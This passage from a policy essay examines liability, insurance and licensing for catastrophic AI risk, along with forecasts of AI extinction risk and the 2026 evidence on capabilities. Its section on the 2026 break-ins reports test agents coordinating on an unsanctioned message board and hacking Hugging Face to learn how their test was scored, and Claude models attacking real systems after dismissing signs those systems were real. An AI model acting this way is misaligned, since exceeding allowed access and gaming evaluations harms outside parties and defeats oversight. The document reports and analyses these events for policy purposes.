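| Tax | Before | Officials able to measure the risk |
| Licensing | Before, by meeting a standard | Tests that reveal the danger, and officials able to refuse |

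In most American accident claims, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is hard when the evidence is inside the company being sued. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law applies this rule to activities it calls abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares these activities to developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

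Strict liability also gives people a reason to consider whether to keep a tiger at all. Under a negligence rule, a careful owner pays nothing for the bites that care can't prevent, and so can ignore them when deciding whether to buy a tiger.

### The bill for a 0.1% risk

Take the $10 million per life that Jones uses as a typical American figure, and apply it to 8 billion people. If a company's next model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the expected cost is:

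0.001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 trillion

The $80 trillion comes to $10,000 for each person alive. The project might still be worthwhile if it brought everyone benefits worth more than that, but the company could not pay the bill. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, $80 trillion is nearly 1,200 years of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. If each life were valued at a tenth as much, the bill would still be nearly 120 years of revenue.

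Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, which means the threat of liability doesn't deter it. Suppose a company could raise $500 billion by selling everything it owns. A 0.1% chance of an accident costing $500 billion gives it an expected loss of $500 million, and it will spend up to that amount to remove the risk. An accident a hundred times worse would cost the company no more, because it has nothing else to lose, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing one.

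If humanity went extinct, the company would not lose even the $500 billion, because no court would be left to order payment. Its managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, and they may stand to gain far more than the rest.

Some officials want to punish people as well as companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Senators from both parties later called for criminal and civil liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The prospect of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay the damages, but like the threat of a lawsuit, it depends on someone surviving to bring the case.

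A tax avoids this problem because the government collects it in advance. But if the yearly risk were above about one in 1.2 million, the tax would exceed the entire revenue of a company with Anthropic's revenue, so it would amount to a ban. Officials would also need to know whether the risk was one in a thousand, which would make the tax $80 trillion, or one in a million, which would make it $80 billion.

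### Charging for accidents that people survive

Weil agrees that compensation isn't feasible in the worst cases, where most of the expected harm from AI lies. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the victims survive. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil would also use them to charge a company for a disaster that could have happened but didn't.

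For example, suppose a company releases an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. If everyone's death is valued at $80 quadrillion, the second risk has an expected cost of $80 million. Only one such release in a hundred causes the smaller accident, so whenever that accident happened, a court would have to add a hundred times that cost, or $8 billion, to the $50 million. Every company considering such a release would then expect to pay $80 million for the extinction risk, as it should.

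Weil would apply punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If an agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers, stronger containment would have helped with both, so the punitive damages could be large. If a delivery robot misreads a road sign and hits a parked car, better pictures of road signs would have prevented the accident without making a catastrophe less likely, so the company would pay only for the car.

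The condition is meant to deal with a problem that Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Companies might remove the warning signs and leave most of the catastrophic risk in place. For instance, they could train agents to avoid the kinds of damage that outsiders notice. Weil wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected, but a court would have to estimate both that connection and the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

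Another obstacle is that American law greatly limits punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $8 billion in the example is 160 times the compensation. Legislators could authorise larger awards, but a statute can't override a constitutional limit.

The proposal also has the same problem it was meant to solve. If the extinction risk in the example were 0.1%, the extra damages would come to $8 quadrillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay in full only if the extinction risk were below about one in 16 million. And a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over might cause no smaller accidents for which a court could punish the company.

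These are good reasons to doubt that Weil's charge could ever equal the full cost. Even so, a company that might owe $8 billion for a $50 million accident would take much more care than one that might owe $50 million.

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less from the courts and see liability as filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers put risks on other people.

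Strict liability had gained support by October 2026. That month, Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that it might not work, might discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last effect is plausible because a developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the customer's business itself.

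### Approval or insurance

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a risk than officials do, but worse when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers usually know more than officials, but for the largest harms they could neither pay nor be sued. Shavell's reasoning therefore favours liability for ordinary accidents and regulatory approval before release for catastrophic risks.

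Compulsory insurance gives an insurer a reason to inspect a developer's safety work and charge a careless one more, because the insurer's own money is at stake. But the insurer can't learn the odds of extinction from past claims, and it has no reason to charge for a claim that nobody would be alive to make. With smaller disasters, the public still tends to bear part of the risk, as it does with nuclear power. American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, and it now makes them share the cost of a large accident up to a total of about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

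Requiring approval before an advanced model is released doesn't involve putting a price on extinction. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose this requirement, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But it is hard to know what to approve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and in many policies, companies said only that they "may consider" steps such as a pause.

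A regulator would struggle to hold a company to promises like these. But the scores measure only what companies had written down, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a regulator could demand much more without waiting for new research.

Some legislators would let approval or disclosure replace liability. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and tested their models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that complying with federal rules should not give companies immunity. The group has the better case where tests are unreliable, because a company with immunity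 has little reason to look for dangers that the official test missed.

If companies can't answer for extinction, perhaps governments should answer for letting them risk it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate this risk in advance. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. No international court could easily force a powerful country to fulfill the duty, so it may be more useful for arguing for a treaty than for bringing a lawsuit.

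### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

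Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

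California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) objects, much as Pigou would have, that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. The complaint alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs that agents had escaped before the attack, and then obstructed the state's investigation.

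The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $200,000, which a company with Anthropic's revenue takes in every minute and a half. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost. An order against unfair practices may matter more to the company than either payment.

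OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Anthropic's disclosures support the second point, but the fact that other laboratories found the same problem would be a weak defence to a claim of negligence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugboats carried radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

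### A defect, an employee's wrong or something new?

Product law is one way to deal with such cases. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). The configuration mistake at Anthropic looks much like an ordinary safety failure, but product law mainly concerns things supplied to others, and these break-ins happened during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Europe's debate about liability now also covers harm before release. Lawmakers there are discussing new rules after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive.

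The law on employees fits the agents' behaviour better. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and never wanted them to happen. The OpenAI agents resembled an employee who breaks into an examiner's office to get a better mark for the firm. An employer can escape liability if the employee was acting for private purposes, but the agents were apparently still working on the test they had been given. The comparison partly fails because an employer is liable only if the employee did something legally wrong. That often depends on what the employee knew or intended, and courts have no settled way to apply those ideas to a model.

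Model legislation in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) states that an AI model is not a legal person and would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. If several developers had worked on the model, a victim could collect the full sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. This largely answers the worry that responsibility disappears when one company trains a model and another adapts it.

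Businesses that only use an AI model would be exempt from the new liability, because the institute thinks they can do little to test or repair it. Coase would have asked whether a user could sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply, such as by not giving an agent access to a bank's payment system. Other laws would still apply to careless users, but the bill gives users no extra reason to take care.

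The bill would also exclude most of the smaller accidents that could serve as early warnings, because it covers only harm that involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A hundred deaths valued at $10 million each come to $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. The bill would therefore work best for large disasters that a company could still pay for, whereas Weil's proposal starts with much smaller accidents.

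The Hugging Face attack may be new in that hundreds of agents pursued a plan no person had chosen. ARI (2026) and many other groups told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents, together with whistleblowers' accounts, showed that the most advanced systems posed catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by government. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which have worked for decades on the side effects of ordinary products.

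Narayanan and Kapoor's principles suggest a less dramatic interpretation, in which the agents had access they didn't need and nobody stopped them soon enough. California's lawsuit is mostly compatible with this. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The state's case is about what people at OpenAI did, so it can succeed without any finding about what the agents wanted.

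Both interpretations leave an identifiable company to sue, which the externality method requires. There may be no such company once agents no longer run on their developer's computers.

### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

Members of Congress have begun to draft rules on liability for unintended harm from AI. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

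The clause is unusually close to the definition of an externality. It also covers unintended actions, which deals with the main legal difficulty that agency creates. Hugging Face would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI had wanted a break-in. But a company still can't pay more than it has, so the clause does little about the largest harms.

The draft's other provisions partly make up for this. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also describes civil penalties and says states could adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the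 strongest of three major bills before Congress, none of which was law in early December 2026. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### When the technology weakens its regulators

All of these tools work only if AI leaves courts, markets and governments in working order. An insurer might use a developer's model to estimate that model's own risk, and a judge might rely on an AI summary of the evidence against an AI company. If the results favoured the industry even slightly, these institutions could keep operating as usual while correcting less and less harm. More fundamentally, Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments that no longer need their citizens' labour will lose much of their reason to protect them.

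Other industries have weakened their regulators too. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created five years earlier to supervise the industry, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. But regulators can recover, as the commission did in 1906 when Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates, which the railways had to accept.

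AI companies have had mixed attitudes to regulation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, which could have protected the public, established companies or both. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill put business interests ahead of safety and might make dangerous releases even harder to stop.

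Later events give some support to the view that this is an ordinary struggle over regulation. The draft leaked, critics attacked it, and by early December Congress had three stronger proposals, none of which would override tougher state laws. California was suing one of the industry's largest companies. Legislators had also anticipated capture. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audited. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this is a lesson from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies had given high ratings to risky securities while being paid by the issuers.

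It's too early to say that these institutions will win. None of the bills has passed, and Hashim and colleagues expect in their newsletter that the AI industry will spend far more on the 2028 election than it did on the 2026 midterms. The railways also spent heavily on politics, but the people who defeated them had sources of income, information and political support that the railways didn't control. Farmers could read newspapers and elect legislators that opposed the railways. The comparison with railways will be less reassuring if journalists, voters and legislators all come to depend on a few companies' AI systems for advice about how to regulate those companies.

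## What evidence could show that AI is unprecedented?

Railways are only one of the precedents people use to predict what AI will do, and the prediction depends heavily on which one they choose. Forecasters call a group of comparable past cases a reference class. If AI is like electricity, people should expect decades of gradual change and no threat to their survival. Nuclear weapons suggest a danger that arrives within a few years and that governments can contain for a long time but not remove. The most alarming comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species, because many large animals died out soon after humans reached their part of the world.

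### How the grouping changes the estimate

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, quantified comparisons like these but warned that the exercise was rough. The figures below give the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction within fifty years. Each group contains several estimates, which Freitas-Groff averaged in two ways.

| AI grouped with | Typical cases | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
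|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Large animals that died out after humans arrived | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | No extinctions so far | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Known threats to human survival | Asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The first figure in the arithmetic column is more than 1,200 times the last, although the facts about AI are the same in every row. If a life is worth $10 million, as Jones assumes, the expected loss ranges from about $4 trillion to more than $5 quadrillion. The grouping can also reverse a decision. In Jones's main comparison, people with a relative risk aversion of 2 should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, so they should accept AI if it is grouped with past inventions but refuse it if it is grouped with new species.

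The choice of average matters nearly as much. One estimate in the species group is as high as 67%, which raises that group's arithmetic mean. The geometric mean gives such high estimates less weight, and by that measure the inventions look more dangerous than the species.

The middle row raises another difficulty, which is how to get a risk above zero from inventions that have never caused an extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical formula that starts with a little uncertainty and reduces it with each harmless case:

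estimated risk = 0.5 ÷ (number of harmless inventions + 1)

For 81 inventions, this gives 0.61%, the lowest figure in the group. Grouping the same inventions into seven broad categories gives 6.25%, about ten times as much. The good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people would have had a 44% chance of surviving all 81 inventions even if each had carried a 1% risk of extinction.

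Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high estimate relies on, namely the effect of humans on other animals. A sceptic can then challenge that comparison, for instance by pointing out that mammoths did not design, train and test the humans who hunted them. Someone who expects a takeover would have to argue that designing AI systems gives people too little control over them for this difference to matter.

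### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe lack the kind of basis insurers have for theirs. A car insurer has records of many similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used different records, which is good enough for setting premiums. For asteroids, astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how often large ones occur. For AI catastrophe, there is neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory. In their view, the closest comparisons provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

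The remaining evidence is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

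A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that we should believe their forecasts about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. A forecaster who habitually reported one-in-a-million chances as one in a hundred could therefore have an excellent reputation.

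Counting past harm doesn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that estimate would be based on current systems, and people are worried about later ones.

Newer surveys have the same weakness, though some of their forecasts can be tested. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. At 10% each, about two of the 18 would be expected to become catastrophic by late 2030. Catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, among other things. At $10 million a life,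 a million deaths is a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss, so the forecast could come true without anything close to the disasters people fear most. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

### The number behind a refusal to estimate

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to give a number. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If the death of everyone counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the restriction is worth its cost when the risk without it is above 1 in 40,000. A government that accepts those figures and still rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below that.

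Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to this version. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that nobody knows what effects such policies would have, including whether they would raise or lower the risk. If the restriction might make a catastrophe more likely, rejecting it implies nothing about how likely one is now. But they also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the earlier essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Their claim about restrictions needs the same kind of support as the estimates they criticise.

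Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Similarly, a jury acquits a defendant who may well be guilty if the prosecution has not proved its case. The rule is harder to apply to an externality, because a bystander who never agreed to the risk could reasonably reject the developer's belief that a new model is safe. Whether or not the government restricts the model, someone will have to live with the consequences of a belief they reject.

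The number is also hard to interpret, because two people who say "5%" may be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Another reader noted that an asteroid forecast can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, which gives a clear estimate of the danger if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them.

People also react differently to the same figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to set a tax rate, but they can still help identify decisions that don't need a better estimate because they would be the same at 0.01% and at 10%.

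### How far ahead can people see?

Even with a good probability, people wouldn't know how the harm would happen or what might prevent it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) thinks people can foresee some of this by asking which hazards and opportunities a plausible new capability would create in today's institutions, rather than predicting how AI will change the world overall. For example, a few large companies own the platforms on which AI agents will operate, so agents will tend to give those companies more power. Other forces might outweigh that tendency, but people can identify it and act on it in advance.

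Lazar calls the limit of such reasoning the technological horizon. Possible worlds fall within it if people can understand them reasonably well from what they know about current AI and society. He compares forecasting beyond it to guessing what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie.

Lazar, like Narayanan and Kapoor, wants to avoid technological determinism. He finds it in much of the theory of existential risk, because some of its supporters believe that superintelligence would end human life whatever society it arrived in. Writers made similar predictions that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democracy by itself, and both proved too simple.

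People who expect an AI takeover could answer that some causes are strong enough to make the details of society irrelevant. A large enough asteroid would kill a city's inhabitants whatever their form of government. That answer is logically sound, but it depends entirely on the claim that AI will become too powerful for any institution to stop. It also doesn't address the slower dangers that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe, where the outcome depends on how people respond.

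Lazar's best example of useful foresight is the early work on discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers showed that these systems would treat some minorities unfairly, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst uses. Lazar believes the harm has been smaller than their work suggested partly because they warned of it. This is plausible but hard to check, since the harm would also have been smaller than they suggested if they had exaggerated it.

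Lazar then asks whether truly transformative AI lies within the horizon. He means AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has abilities whose details are hard to anticipate. He thinks it does, because there is a real chance that today's leading companies will build such AI within a decade and that it will resemble current systems. He compares the likely resemblance to that between GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

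A similar design may reveal little about what later systems can do. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, but someone who understood it perfectly in 2019 would still have had trouble predicting that its successors would work as agents and break into other companies' computers. If AI systems begin to design their successors, as Good expected, even the similarity in design may disappear. Lazar's approach works better for the first transformative systems than for whatever those systems go on to create.

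### Do the persuasion paradoxes excuse missing evidence?

Nielsen has a different explanation for why nobody has given a detailed, convincing account of how superintelligence would cause extinction. He lists three "persuasion paradoxes":

1. If people can describe a path to extinction in detail today, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence.
2. A strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would not come true.
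3. The most direct way to persuade sceptics is to publish a workable method of killing everyone, which sensible people don't want to do.

Nielsen concedes that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could say which materials might sustain a chain reaction and why this would release enormous energy, rather than asking him to trust their intuition. Nielsen suspects that many economists dismiss existential risk because, unlike physicists and chemists, they have little sense of what may be hidden in nature, though he adds that physicists often have equally poor intuitions about scarcity.

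Under the first paradox, people who warn of an AI takeover don't have to say how it would happen, but they still need evidence that AI systems would be able to do it. A beginner can't predict which moves a chess grandmaster will use to win, but can look up the grandmaster's results. Similarly, people can test whether AI systems outperform experts at planning, persuasion or hacking, and whether the systems resist correction, without knowing how a takeover would go.

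Successful prevention, the subject of the second paradox, usually leaves evidence. Governments restricted CFCs before the worst damage to the ozone layer, but scientists could still measure the chemicals and the thinning of the layer. The third paradox is a good reason not to publish a recipe for a pathogen, but researchers could still show it to a few trusted reviewers, who could confirm that the danger is real.

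Together, the paradoxes show only that if nobody would publish a detailed account of the danger, whether or not it was real, the lack of one isn't evidence either way. Sceptics shouldn't treat it as proof of safety, but it can't count in favour of the risk either, because the same reasoning would then support any sufficiently mysterious threat.

### The cost of waiting to find out

Waiting for better evidence has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know them, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. In the early days of the car, a British royal commission thought one of its most serious problems was the dust it raised from unsealed roads. People had already built their towns around cars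 by the time they understood what cars did to cities and the air.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could correct later and limiting the harm from mistakes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience.

The dilemma applies more to some AI systems than to others. A company can, within hours, change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which was never possible with millions of cars. But nobody can recall a model whose files are already public. Lazar notes that companies can deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update, so it may be widely used before anyone has studied its effects. Waiting is much safer if control declines slowly and evidence accumulates quickly. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how quickly evidence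 is accumulating.

### The record on capability

AI capabilities have grown very fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

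Mathematics shows the same pattern. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch also combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best. At the earlier rate, a five-point rise would have taken about four months.

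This evidence separates the two views less well than it might seem to. In their joint statement of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents from the AI Futures Project thought that AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They included ARC-AGI-3 among these tests, though it had not yet come out. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their view that high scores on such tests don't show that AI can replace the people who do the work.

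A low benchmark score used to be some evidence that a model was not dangerous, but that evidence is lost when models score high. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, predicts that by mid-2027 no test created in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. The post recommends studying how much AI helps people with real tasks instead.

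Both camps agreed in the joint statement that AI systems would probably not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals, in slightly fewer steps than the standard method needs. Scott Aaronson discusses them in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). By late November, OpenAI had proved how few steps are possible in the standard model of such calculations, and a computer had checked the proof, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026). The forecasters could say that they meant laboratory science, or that people still chose the problem, but they plainly did not expect results like these by 2026.

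The evidence about AI research is more mixed, but it matters more because the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on it. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, using methods that beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though success was clearly measurable for all ten.

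Judging which research is worth doing seems much harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and none did clearly better than guessing. Both sets of results suggest that AI is still much better at research with checkable answers than at deciding what to research. The November scores also give reason to doubt that general progress will close that gap automatically. But 92 pairs is a small sample, and researchers often disagree about which ideas are good.

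### The record on the economy

The economic effects have been much smaller. Thompson observed in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace.

The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. The effect is modest because most of the money is spent on imports. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. This growth comes from building and financing AI, so it is weak evidence on whether AI makes other work more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

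Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. At that pace, employment would take more than thirty years to halve. The fall is also uneven. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries often move to similar jobs with lower pay, an external cost that total employment figures don't measure.

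Adoption looks much faster if we count users or money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Electricity didn't reach people that quickly. But asking a chatbot for advice changes much less than reorganising a factory does, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast was mainly about the second kind of change.

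### What each side can absorb

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the superintelligence view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each claim is partly about direction and partly about speed. The record supports the direction of the first claim fairly well, but it provides much less evidence about how quickly the other two will follow, if they do.

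The normal technology view is consistent with almost any test score and with heavy job losses in a few occupations, because its supporters expected high scores and listed such losses among the likely harms. Weak economic figures are consistent with the AI Futures Project's view, because its members agreed in the joint statement that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI". Both camps used that term to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. The high test scores and flat productivity figures of 2026 therefore refute neither side.

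The economic figures are even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because attackers don't have to wait for firms to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept. A disastrous cyberattack could happen while productivity is still flat.

Both sides have said something about what would prove them wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He also thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. These statements are compatible, but the exception needs a definition. Without one, a supporter could describe any gradual acceleration as normal and any sudden one as the exception.

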